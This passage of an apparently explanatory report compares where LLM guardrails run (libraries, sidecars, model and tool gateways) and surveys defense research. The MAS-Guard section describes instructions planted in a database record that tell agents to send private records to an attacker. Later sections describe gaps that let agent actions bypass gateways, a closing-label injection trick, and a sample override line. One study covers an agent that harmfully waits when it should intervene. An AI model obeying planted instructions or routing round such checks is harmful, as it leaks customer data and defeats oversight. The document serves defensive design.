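The chatbot runs the function before it displays or stores the draft. A draft stating that the policy covers water damage up to £5,000 passes because it describes the policy without promising anything. If the draft says "We'll pay you £4,200 on Friday" while the claim is under review, the customer gets the replacement sentence. Once a handler approves the claim, the chatbot can display the original sentence. A check based only on the text can't distinguish these two cases.

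The first step, `find_payout_promise`, is the unreliable one because it has to interpret language, probably with a small model. It could miss a promise such as "Go ahead and book the builder, the money's on its way." The remaining steps are a database lookup and a comparison. The customer's identity comes from the session and the claim's status comes from the claims database, so a customer typing "my claim was approved yesterday" doesn't change the result.

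A working version would also need to handle customers with more than one claim. A customer may have an approved claim for the kitchen and another under review for a car, and `find_claim` should return nothing if it can't determine which one the draft is about. Developers would also need to add a line comparing the promised amount with the approved amount. Without it, the rule would let through a promise of £9,000 on a claim that a handler had approved for £4,200.

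If the insurer later gave the chatbot a tool for issuing payments, the check on that tool could skip the language step. The tool call would contain a claim number and an amount, and ordinary code could compare both with the database.

The function could run in any of the three libraries, with small differences. A Guardrails AI validator would return a failure with the replacement sentence as its fix value. In NeMo, the function could be a custom action in an output rail, on the default engine. In the Agents SDK, an output guardrail can only trip and halt the run, so the code that catches the error would have to supply the replacement sentence.

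### Roles and routes between agents

When several agents work together, a message from one becomes an instruction to the next. Each agent's own checks may miss a problem because no agent has all the information.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Oracle's AI group, gives the example of an application that emails department statistics to someone the user names. A coordinating agent asks a database agent for the numbers and a notification agent to send them. An attacker has planted instructions in a database record for the agents to send private records to another address.

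MAS-Guard has two layers of checks against this. The first, A-Guard, runs inside each agent whose code the developers can modify. Its three checks are all built on a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. One looks for injected instructions in what the user typed, another does the same for tool results, and the third tests whether an action that changes something fits the user's request. In the example, the check on tool results should find the planted text before the database agent reads it.

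The second layer works on messages between agents. The application's owner writes a charter for each role, setting out:

- what the agent is for;
- which message formats it accepts and produces;
- which kinds of content, such as passwords or personal data, must not appear in its messages;
- which topics its messages may or may not cover;
- which capabilities it may use, such as internet access or running code.

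A central configuration connects each running agent to its charter and lists the permitted routes. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and capabilities, so it can refuse a direct message from the database agent to the email service. A classifier checks topics and could stop a request to email someone the user never authorized.

Every check reports whether it found a violation and why. MAS-Guard then applies the owner's settings to choose one of four decisions: allow the message, send the agent feedback so it can correct itself, pause until the user confirms, or block the message. If several checks lead to different decisions, the strictest applies. If an optional time limit runs out before the checks finish, the current version allows the message.

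Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six sets of attacks, with 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless tasks. They compared it with eight other defenses, including LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail system. LlamaFirewall checks for prompt injection, agents that have drifted from the user's goal, and unsafe code.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no guardrail | With LlamaFirewall | With MAS-Guard | Score on harmless tasks, no guardrail | With MAS-Guard |
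|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 24.0% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 17.1% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success rate with all three models and only slightly reduced performance on harmless tasks. Some of the stricter defenses blocked more attacks on individual tests but made the agents much less useful. With GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, a tool-checking model called ToolSafe reduced successful attacks on one test from 44.6% to 4.3%, but its overall score on harmless tasks was 40.5%.

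The averages depend heavily on one test, OverThink, which makes up 35% of the attack cases. Its attacks only make a model spend tokens on pointless reasoning. With GPT-5.6-Terra, MAS-Guard reduced the success rate of these attacks from 34.5% to zero, which accounts for more than half of its overall improvement. If OverThink is excluded, MAS-Guard reduces the average success rate from about 23% to about 7.5%, a drop of about two-thirds rather than the reported 82%.

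With GPT-5.6-Terra, LlamaFirewall reduced attacks on a single agent's tools from 44.6% to 19.6%, but reduced attacks using instructions that spread between agents only from 24.0% to 22.7%. The comparison favored MAS-Guard, because an AI coding tool had written MAS-Guard's charters for each test from that test's documentation and some sample cases. A company's developers would know their own application just as well, but they wouldn't have documentation of the attacks it will face.

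Kachuee and colleagues also turned off parts of the system to see which mattered. With GPT-5.6-Terra, A-Guard alone cut the overall attack rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, and adding the topic checks cut it to 5.1%. On the test of instructions spreading between agents, A-Guard alone barely changed the rate (24.0% to 23.8%), but adding the topic checks reduced it to 12.0%. The checks on routes, formats and capabilities, used alone, lowered the overall rate only to 26.4%, probably because most of these attacks use permitted routes and formats, as the planted text in the database would.

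In one test, a request began with a quiz for a single student and expanded into access to every student's records. A-Guard and the checks on routes and formats let it through, but the topic rules in the agent's charter stopped it. Those rules depended on someone writing down what the agent was for, and a vague charter would have let the request pass.

MAS-Guard can check only the messages going in and out of a third-party agent whose code the developers can't modify. If that agent uses a hidden tool, checking those messages can't undo what the tool did.

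### A guard beside each copy of the application

When guardrails are packaged as a library, teams can end up using different versions of the checks, and a tampered package would run with all of the application's access. A sidecar runs the checks outside the application but can still read the application's data if the company allows it.

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, November 2026) describes a guard that could run this way. The guard protects ordinary web applications against broken access control, where an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to have what they request. It is not a guardrail for language models, but the claims database behind the insurer's chatbot needs the same protection.

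On a site where users store private books, an attacker can sign in with a valid account and request Alice's book by its title. The request looks like a legitimate one, and if the developers left out the ownership check, the site returns the book. BACGUARD sits in front of the site and verifies the attacker's sign-in token. It then matches the requested address to a type of record that only owners may read, and looks up the book's owner in the site's database. The owner is Alice, so BACGUARD blocks the request. It derives most of its rules automatically from the site's API documentation or traffic, and from the links between its database tables.

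Ndebugre, a researcher at North Carolina A&T State University, tried five attacks on a deliberately vulnerable application, 30 times each. Without protection, 98% of the attempts succeeded. BACGUARD's main configuration blocked all 150 attempts and none of the 810 legitimate requests, while a conventional web application firewall blocked 40% of the attacks and 25% of the legitimate requests. BACGUARD also blocked every attack on five other applications, including attacks on known vulnerabilities in Grafana, Kanboard and Gitea. It blocked none of a further 1,732 scripted legitimate requests. The six applications had only 14 distinct attack scenarios between them, so the results cover a limited range of attacks.

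The database lookup accounts for most of this success. When Ndebugre gave the same facts to Open Policy Agent, a standard rule engine, it made the same decisions about incoming requests. BACGUARD uses a language model for only about one decision in ten, mainly to check whether a response contains someone else's data. The median decision takes about 1 ms, but in a test with 300 simultaneous requests, decisions that needed the model took about two seconds. Throughput fell from 232 to 42 requests per second.

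Ownership is also too simple a rule for many records. In a set of made-up cases with shared records, an owner-only rule blocked three of five legitimate requests. In a vehicle-service application, both the car's owner and the assigned mechanic may read a repair report, and BACGUARD had to follow two links through the database to allow both. When the links are ambiguous, BACGUARD leaves the decision to the application or to further review.

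Ndebugre recommends running one guard as a sidecar beside each copy of the application and having all the guards query a read replica, a read-only copy of the database. This keeps the checks local and avoids a central bottleneck. The experiments used a single proxy, so the sidecar arrangement is untested.

At the insurer, such a guard could be placed in front of the claims service to stop the chatbot from retrieving one customer's policy for another. It would work only if the chatbot passed on each customer's own session. If the chatbot signed in with one shared account, its requests couldn't be matched to individual customers, so the guard couldn't block the wrong ones.

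A replica can also be slightly out of date. If the payout rule read a replica that was ten seconds behind, it would withhold a correct answer from a customer whose claim had just been approved. More seriously, it could let through a promise on a claim whose approval a handler had just withdrawn.

### A shared service that the application calls

NeMo Guardrails can also run as a server, so that many applications can share one installation. The insurer's security team would maintain the rails on that server, and each application would send text to it over the network.

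An application can send its whole chat request to the server, which applies the rails, calls the model and returns the answer. Or it can ask only for a verdict. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* describes a response of either "success" or "blocked", with the name of the rail responsible for a block. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* suggests also using the verdict-only option for retrieved documents and tool data. Amazon's ApplyGuardrail fits into an application in the same way.

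Like Model Armor, the verdict-only option centralizes the decision and leaves enforcement to each application. If the team behind the injury-report tool sent only its drafts, the security team's server would have no record of the tool's other text. If the team displayed the summary despite a "blocked" verdict, the server's log would look the same as if the team had obeyed the verdict.

The application keeps some control even when the server handles the whole request. In NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model*, the request names the set of rails to use and can turn off individual types of rail. It can also include details such as the customer's ID and account type, which rules like the insurer's payout check need. The server depends on the application to supply those details correctly. NVIDIA leaves identity and the choice of policy to the application, and cautions against assuming the open-source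 server can enforce rules across a whole company by itself.

The insurer could reduce this dependence by giving the model provider's credentials only to the server, so that an application couldn't reach the model without going through the rails. The shared service would then be a gateway for model calls. For tool calls, Red Hat describes connecting the NeMo service to a separate gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. That gateway enforces the same rails on the tool calls that pass through it.

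## Which traffic and actions reach the check

A guardrail can check only what passes through its enforcement point. Coverage is the share of traffic or actions that passes through that point. Even an excellent injection detector at the insurer's gateway would miss a request that an application sends straight to the provider.

The coverage figure also depends on what the insurer counts. Suppose that in one week the gateway handles every model request from the claims chatbot, but the chatbot's database lookups take another path and a claims handler pastes a police statement into a personal chatbot account. The insurer could report 100% coverage if it counts only the claims chatbot's model requests, or a much lower figure if it also counts the lookups and the use of personal accounts.

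### Making the gateway the only route

A policy requiring developers to use the gateway is easy to ignore. A company can enforce it by keeping the providers' keys away from applications and blocking direct connections to the providers.

PayPal's credential brokering forces traffic through the gateway. Developers and registered applications hold only internal credentials, so an application that calls the provider directly cannot authenticate. Sasidharan and colleagues present brokering mainly as a way to avoid scattering keys across applications.

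At the insurer, each application already holds its own key, so the developers would first point each application at the gateway, and the security team would then revoke the old keys. Until the security team does so, applications can still use those keys to bypass the gateway.

A gateway may not run every check on every request that passes through it. PayPal turns on data-loss prevention separately for each use case, through configuration and a flag on the request. A company with a similar setup should know both how much traffic crosses the gateway and how much of that traffic the gateway scans for personal data.

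Withholding keys also doesn't stop an engineer from opening a private account with the provider and using that account's key at work. Outbound network rules can prevent the key's use, at least on the company's own servers, by blocking connections to outside addresses from every machine except the gateway's.

These rules have to come from outside the gateway. Istio, an open-source system for managing traffic between services, can send outbound traffic through a dedicated proxy called an egress gateway. Istio's *Egress Gateways* warns that Istio can't securely enforce this by itself, because a program that bypasses its sidecar proxy can connect to the outside directly, so a firewall or a Kubernetes network policy has to enforce it. *Egress gateway*, from the software company Solo.io, also recommends a network policy that blocks all other outbound traffic. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for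 using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* describes a setup that runs the egress gateway on dedicated machines and applies different firewall rules to different groups of machines.

Such rules would work well for the claims chatbot, which runs on the insurer's servers. They wouldn't cover a coding agent on an engineer's laptop connected to a home network unless the insurer routed the laptop's traffic through its own network.

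### AI use that never touches the gateway

Some AI use, such as features in bought software, bypasses the gateway even when a company carefully blocks direct calls to models. If the insurer's word processor has a button that summarizes a document, the vendor's servers send the text to a model under the vendor's own contract. The insurer has no API key to withhold, and its firewall records only a connection to a vendor that staff need to reach anyway. The insurer can control the feature only through the settings the vendor offers.

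Model providers also run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers. The gateway forwards one request and receives one answer, and any searches happen in between. The gateway can refuse a request that turns on such a tool, but it can't check individual searches before they run. The provider may offer its own checks at that point, as Microsoft does for tool calls in its Foundry agent service.

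Companies have studied employees' own accounts more than any other source. Published estimates of the use of these accounts range from 12% to 88%, largely because the estimates measure different things. Most come from companies that sell related products or advice.

The highest figure comes from an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, who said that 88% of employees with AI access from their employer also use personal AI tools for business tasks, according to ITPro's *Upskill your staff in AI or expect them to quit, says Gartner*. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries early in the year. The career platform Resume Now found that 76% of 1,020 employees used AI tools they had found themselves, according to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026). But 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools, or only free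 public ones, so many of them had no approved tool to bypass. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 people at larger organizations found that up to one-third used AI without IT oversight, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

Telemetry doesn't depend on people's memories, but it covers only the vendor's customers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai bought. The report found that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under a corporate identity, 14% ran on a personal subscription. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside any license the employer manages.

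*An AI Reality Check*, a report by the security company Netskope, found that 12% of users bypass approved tools for personal ones each week. An earlier Netskope report, covered by TechCentral.ie, found that the share of workplace AI users with personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year, which suggests that approved accounts replace some use of personal accounts.

Conversations from company accounts can bypass the gateway too. Akamai found that 91% of conversations with the Microsoft 365 version of Copilot, an assistant built into office software, came from company accounts. Those conversations may be well governed, but they go through Microsoft's service rather than the customer's own model gateway.

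Blocking the best-known sites would stop only part of the private use. In Akamai's data, the top four AI applications are each used by more than 20% of an organization's staff on average, while many others have few users and are known to few security teams. Harish Peri of the identity company Okta told Human Resources Director that outright bans tend to make use even less visible.

These gaps give neither design an advantage, because the insurer also can't embed its own guardrails in a vendor's word processor or an employee's private chatbot.

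### Fifteen kinds of action

Agents create another coverage problem because they do more than exchange text with a model. The software that runs an agent, often called its harness, can carry out the model's requests in several ways. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) identified 15 kinds of action and worked out which ones a check could reach from each of eight placements. One has no check, three use a gateway, three put checks in the agent's own software, and one uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to open files or connect to a network.

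| Where the check runs | Kinds of action checked, out of 15 | What the check receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | The full content of the tool request |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools | 3 | The full content of the tool request |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 | Tool name, values and session |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

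The counts come from analyzing the designs and exclude cases that depend on how a company connects the parts. Adding a gateway to the checks in the agent's software gives those checks more information but leaves the total at five. A check in the kernel covers the most kinds of action but has the least information about each. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool requested it or in which session, and it also receives events from unrelated programs.

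Toyoda and colleagues put proxies that handle only model traffic in the same class as no enforcement. This slightly understates what model gateways can do, since they can withhold a reply containing a tool call so that the agent never receives it. Once the agent has received the reply, however, a model gateway cannot control what the agent's software does with it.

The researchers then tested all eight placements. They replayed the same 15 actions through a real agent harness, without a model, so that every run was identical. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared that record with the guardrail's log. If the sensor recorded an action that the guardrail had neither checked nor blocked, the action counted as a bypass. Each run began only after the guardrail had refused a forbidden test action, so a guardrail that was still starting up couldn't distort the result.

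With permission checks in the agent's software and a gateway in front of its remote tools, the guardrails checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including file changes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. In a separate setup, outbound network rules stopped both direct network connections, as the kernel's record confirmed. This is direct evidence that such rules block connections that bypass a gateway.

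The kernel-level guardrail, ActPlane, did worse in practice than in theory. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed every tool call, because coverage depends on which kernel events the product monitors. All seven were among the eight that the other guardrails had missed, so the two approaches together might have checked 14, but the researchers didn't run them together. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried, which would be a nuisance for a company whose machines run different versions.

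The 15 test actions included only four of the 15 kinds of action, so coverage of the other 11 was analyzed but not tested. "Checked" means only that an action reached an enforcement point, where a badly written rule could still have allowed it.

The counts also give every kind of action equal weight, however common or harmful it is. A tool gateway checks one kind of action, but it would cover everything the insurer's chatbot does if the policy lookup, claim form and account-change tool were all behind it and the chatbot had no other way to act. The same gateway would miss most of the coding agent's work, because that agent mostly edits files and runs commands.

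### Gateways for tool calls

Many tool gateways are built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the AI application calls them. The server may run on another machine, or the client may start it on the user's computer. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) proposes placing a gateway between client and server. The client connects to the gateway, which checks each call and forwards it to the right server.

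A gateway in this position can block individual tools. GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools when Errico and colleagues wrote, including some that delete files, but an engineer may need only those that read code changes. Servers can also add tools at any time, and most AI applications pick them up automatically. If the gateway has a list of approved tools, it answers calls to a new tool with a "tool unavailable" message until an administrator has reviewed the tool.

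Some misbehavior happens beyond the gateway, inside the tool server. In September 2025, an altered version of an unofficial server for the email service Postmark began copying every email to an attacker. The server added the extra recipient itself, so a gateway inspecting the agent's call would have found an ordinary email. To address this problem, Errico and colleagues recommend a private registry in which security staff examine each server, lock its version, and examine it again before allowing an update.

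Their claim that users can't bypass the gateway's controls is true only if the company closes the local route. Their design does this by allowing only approved tool servers on users' machines and running the others in isolated containers that the company manages. In guardscope's terms, putting local tool servers behind the gateway raises the number of kinds of action that reach the check from one to three. The gateway still doesn't check anything the agent does without calling an MCP server.

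Errico and colleagues describe three drawbacks of a gateway. Each tool call crosses an extra network and policy layer, which adds delay unless the gateway is close to the agents. The gateway also concentrates configuration, keys and incident response in one new component, which needs engineers to run it. If it isn't built with redundant copies, its failure can cut off every agent's tools at once. They report no measurements of the delay and treat "no user-perceptible latency increase" as a design goal. One of the three authors works at MintMCP, which sells an MCP gateway, so the paper deserves credit for spelling out these drawbacks.

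A tool gateway is usually separate from the gateway for model traffic. PayPal, for example, is still working on routing tool calls through the same entry point as model calls.

### Whether the position matters

Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate protects equally well in a library, a sidecar or a gateway because the same call, context and policy produce the same decision in all three. Protection then depends on every call with side effects reaching the check.

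In testing, ScopeGate denied all 48 prepared attempts to get an unauthorized call past it. In another 40 rounds, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. But these tests sent the calls to ScopeGate, so they don't measure how many calls would reach it in a real deployment.

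The argument is sound, but its first condition is hard to meet. Toyoda and colleagues' counts differ between placements because different actions pass through each one. If a company moved ScopeGate from the agent's software to a tool gateway, some calls would no longer reach it, though its verdicts on the rest would stay the same.

Several applications may also be able to cause the same effect. Suppose the chatbot's code checks every change to a payout account, and the insurer later lets its claims handlers' tool make the same change. The chatbot's check still works but no longer covers all account changes. A check in front of the claims service would cover both applications, because both must use that service to change an account. *Metis* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents that use tools, concludes more generally that a check must report which routes to an effect it covers.

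Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every attempt to use a protected power pass the check. *ZeroGate* (2026) applies this requirement to claims about what a check covers. It says that these claims must exclude routes the check doesn't reach, and that connections that only observe traffic need a visible label. The paper reports that its own research version falls short of this standard against a hostile caller who holds a valid token.

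### Applications without a guardrail

Embedded guardrails also have a coverage gap, because they protect only the applications whose teams installed them. For example, an application built on one of the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited lacks per-call authorization until a developer adds it.

Suppose the insurer grows to 40 applications, and the teams behind 36 of them install the company's guardrail library. The library then covers 90% of applications, but only 70% of traffic if the other four handle 30% of requests. The 36 applications may also have gaps where a developer forgot to route a call through the library.

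A gateway that holds the only keys covers a new application's model traffic from the first call, even if its developers have never thought about guardrails. It can also help find applications that lack embedded checks. An application needs a registered credential to use a gateway like PayPal's, so the register lists the applications that call models. The insurer could compare that list with a list of applications whose embedded guardrails have passed a test, and identify the four missing from the second list.

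## What the check knows about the application

A gateway can receive every request and still lack the facts it needs to judge one. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) similarly argued that a computer network can't perform certain functions completely and correctly without the knowledge and help of the applications at its ends. They added that an incomplete version provided by the network may still be worth having because it improves performance.

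"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet of data for transmission errors. But the first computer may misread its disk, or faulty memory may garble the data after it arrives. Comparing the finished copy with the original catches all of these errors, and only the file transfer program can do that. Once it does, the network's checks only reduce how often the program has to try again.

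At MIT, gateways linking several local networks checked the data on every hop, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes in about every million while it copied data internally, where no check applied. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

The insurer's developers could make a similar mistake by leaving the payout check out of the chatbot because the gateway already screens the chatbot's answers. The gateway might detect a promise to pay £4,200, but it can't look up whether a claims handler has approved the claim.

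A passage on encryption in the paper also supports central checks. An application that encrypts its own messages doesn't need the network to encrypt them again. But the network may still encrypt everything to stop a misbehaving user or program from sending out information that should stay inside. This protection can be crude, with one key shared by all computers, because it doesn't need to distinguish one user from another. Saltzer and colleagues call the two kinds of encryption complementary, since neither meets both requirements. A gateway's scan for passwords and card numbers is similarly useful because it works without the application's cooperation and needs little information about the application.

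### What a model call leaves out

An application sends the model a system prompt, messages and tool definitions. It also has facts that may not appear in them, such as who the user is and where a piece of text came from. These facts are the application context, and many checks need them.

| Information | Does a model call carry it? | Checks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The application's job | Usually, in the system prompt | Off-topic checks |
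| The conversation so far | Yes, if the application resends it | Checks for attacks spread over several messages |
| The tools on offer | Yes, as tool definitions | Checks on which tools the model may request |
| The user's role | Usually not | Harmful-content checks and tool authorization |
| The user's data permissions | Usually not | Personal-data checks and tool authorization |
| The origin of each passage | Only partly | Prompt-injection and grounding checks |
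| Business records, such as a claim's status | Only if the application has looked them up | Checks on promises and actions |
| What will happen to the output | Usually not | Output checks, especially on code and commands |

Masking a customer's own phone number in a chatbot's answer is a nuisance, but showing them another customer's number is a data breach. A gateway may not be able to distinguish the two cases because the answers can look identical, whereas the chatbot can compare the number with the customer's record.

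Message roles, such as system, user and tool, only partly identify where text came from. A gateway can use them to separate a tool's result from the user's message, but it can't separate the insurer's policy wording from a customer's uploaded letter if the chatbot pastes both into one message. The difference matters because "Disregard the previous section" is ordinary drafting in a policy document but a possible attack in the letter.

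### When harmless documents change the verdict

A gateway that reads the assembled prompt receives far more text than the customer typed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how that extra text affects a guardrail's verdict. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a set of documents and adding the results to the prompt, as the claims chatbot does with policy clauses.

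The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets. They ran each query through five guardrail models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were prompted to act as guardrails. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages related to each query, added the top five, and ran the guardrails again. The passages were harmless and the queries were unchanged, so a robust guardrail would have returned the same verdicts.

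Adding the passages changed the guardrails' verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of these changes were from right to wrong, meaning the guardrail passed a harmful query it had previously caught. The share of harmful queries the guardrails missed rose by about 7 percentage points.

To test output checks, the researchers had eight models generate 54,179 answers to the queries. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, with a range of 5% to 15%. The answers weren't labeled with correct verdicts, so the researchers examined 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong.

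GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five guardrails on inputs but the least stable on outputs. A company would therefore have to test a guardrail separately on inputs and outputs.

A single passage had a substantial effect, and adding more changed the flip rate only modestly. For Llama Guard 4, however, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Random passages also caused flips, though fewer for most of the guardrails. A different search method lowered the flip rates but didn't eliminate the flips.

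Another test used 1,569 harmless queries from test sets designed to catch guardrails that refuse too much. The input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but here only a third of the flips went from right to wrong. Harmless passages therefore seem to push guardrails toward "safe", which reduces false blocks but lets more harmful requests through. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate informational text with safe content or default to "safe" when the input is complicated. Pages of policy wording could have the same effect at the insurer, although the study used only Wikipedia text.

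Two simple remedies helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. At that setting, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens in about 20% of cases and gave no verdict. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five on inputs and all five on outputs. On inputs, though, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a right verdict to a wrong one for four of the five.

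The application can avoid much of this problem because it has the customer's words before it adds anything to them. It can send only those words to the guardrail, and send each retrieved document to a separate check for planted instructions. The study added only harmless passages, so it doesn't measure how well guardrails find such instructions. If the customer's latest message is too short to judge by itself, such as "What about the other one?", the application has to include the earlier turns.

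### When the same words deserve different verdicts

Retrieved passages about Wikipedia topics shouldn't change a verdict, but other kinds of context should. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much context affects people's judgments about whether a model should answer a question. It described each context using contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research for judging a flow of information by who sends what to whom and under what conditions.

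*CASE-Bench*, Stanford AIMS Lab's summary of the released data, lists 450 harmful-looking queries, each with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large, statistically significant effect on their judgments. Seven language models, all now old, matched the majority judgment between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. Commercial models in particular disagreed with people in the safe contexts, where a model risks refusing a reasonable request.

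The right verdict can also depend on the individual user, as *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* argues. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues make this point about advice on money and health. At the insurer, a chatbot might suggest a cheaper policy under which the customer pays the first £2,000 of any claim. The same suggestion, word for word, could be sensible for a customer with savings and harmful for one without.

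For agents, whether an action is safe can depend on the state of the system. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) presents 24 scenarios in which new information makes the cautious choice harmful. In one, a process on a file server is writing a lot of data to disk. This fits a scheduled archiving job, so the agent should log it and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the process has overwritten more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds and added ".locked" to their names. Ransomware does this, so the agent should now stop the process immediately.

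Choi and Kwon tested whether guardrails would catch an agent that kept waiting when it should have intervened. They gave only the proposed action to three guardrails: a set of text patterns, Llama Guard 4, and a language model with a fixed company policy. None caught any of the 24 harmful choices, because "log and wait for review" looks harmless. The model with the fixed policy wrongly flagged six of the 24 correct interventions. When they gave the same model the system's current state, it caught all 24 harmful choices and flagged none of the correct interventions.

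They describe this perfect score as an upper limit because the guardrail had the same readings as the agent and there were few scenarios. The result doesn't show that the check has to run inside the application. An agent may include the monitor's readings in its request to the model, and a gateway that handles this request would receive them too. A gateway for tool calls would receive only the command unless someone also sent it the readings.

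### When masking changes the answer

A check that lacks context can damage a legitimate task without blocking it, as when PayPal's gateway masks a date that the model needs to apply an age rule. Sasidharan and colleagues configure data protection separately for each use case because use cases differ in data sensitivity, security zone, and tolerance for false positives.

The gateway can replace the values it detects with invented ones, a method called pseudonymization. The gateway keeps the original values only while it handles the request. Sasidharan and colleagues consider this method well suited to conversations because the text keeps its normal format and the provider never receives the detected values.

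But it could make an age calculation worse. Suppose the insurer's injury-report tool has to work out whether a claimant was a child when an accident happened in May 2026. The claimant was born on 14 March 2009, but the gateway replaces that date with 2 June 1987, so the model concludes that the claimant was an adult. The gateway then restores the real date, and the claims handler reads that someone born in March 2009 was an adult in May 2026. A masked date would at least have made it obvious that something was missing.

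A better replacement would preserve the claimant's age, but the gateway would need some indication that age was relevant. The application could avoid the problem by calculating the age in ordinary code and stating in the prompt that the claimant was 17. The provider would then receive the age instead of the full date of birth.

### Identifying the application and its text

A gateway has to identify the application before it can apply the right settings. If the insurer gave each application its own credential, as PayPal does, its gateway could apply one set of rules to the claims chatbot and another to the injury-report tool, where descriptions of violence are normal. An application couldn't get another's rules just by changing a name in the request.

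Every conversation with the chatbot would arrive under the same application identity, so the credential wouldn't identify the customer. A rule that depends on whose policy the customer is asking about would need more information.

Applications can supply more information as metadata, such as the name of a workflow. PayPal accepts such tags from the internal platforms that call its gateway on behalf of users. It rejects unknown tag names and limits their size. The tags help PayPal attribute spending and usage, but they never give a caller access to more models or a larger quota. This makes a false tag less dangerous, but it also means a tag can't safely unlock an exception to a rule.

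Labels within the request, like those AWS's guardrail service accepts, can separate the user's words from the rest. Telling the guardrail model to ignore documents worked poorly in the retrieval study's experiment with prompts, which suggests that the service should instead remove the other text before the model reads it.

Such labels depend on the application's code. If a developer marks the customer's message but forgets the text of an uploaded letter, an attacker can put instructions in the letter. If the labels are ordinary text inside the prompt, a customer might type the closing label and write an attack after it. The application can avoid this by putting each passage in a separate field, or by including in the labels a random string that the customer can't guess.

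### Sending the application's own rules

Many guardrail models classify text under a fixed set of categories. Some newer ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, accept a written policy along with the text, so each application can supply its own definition of a violation. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes another model of this kind, which also explains the violations it finds so that a different model can use the explanation to correct its answer.

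The insurer could give such a model its rule against promising unapproved payouts. The gateway could run the model, and the developers who understand the chatbot could write the rule. The chatbot would still have to send the model the claim's status, because the model has no access to the claims database.

A model may also apply a definition of "unsafe" that it learned in training instead of the policy it receives. *SingGuard* (2026) explains that guardrails often learn to match surface features of a text to a fixed label, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. It addresses this by training the model on the same text under different policies, with the correct label recalculated for each one. *LPG* (2026) uses a similar idea as a test. For some unsafe examples, it removes every rule that the text violates and changes the correct answer to "safe", so a guardrail that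 still returns "unsafe" isn't following the rules it was given.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how accurately models apply supplied policies. They used 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- The easiest policies have about 16 rules, which the model can apply separately.
- The middle level adds exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter, for a total of about 29 rules.
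- The hardest policies express the same kinds of rule in an invented framework with unfamiliar terms, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

Each model had to identify which rules a conversation violated. Some models received the whole policy at once, while others judged one rule at a time, with any relevant exceptions already placed next to it. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list of violated rules was exactly right.

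| Model | Rules supplied | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion parameters) | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion parameters) | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard | One at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
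| DynaGuard | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

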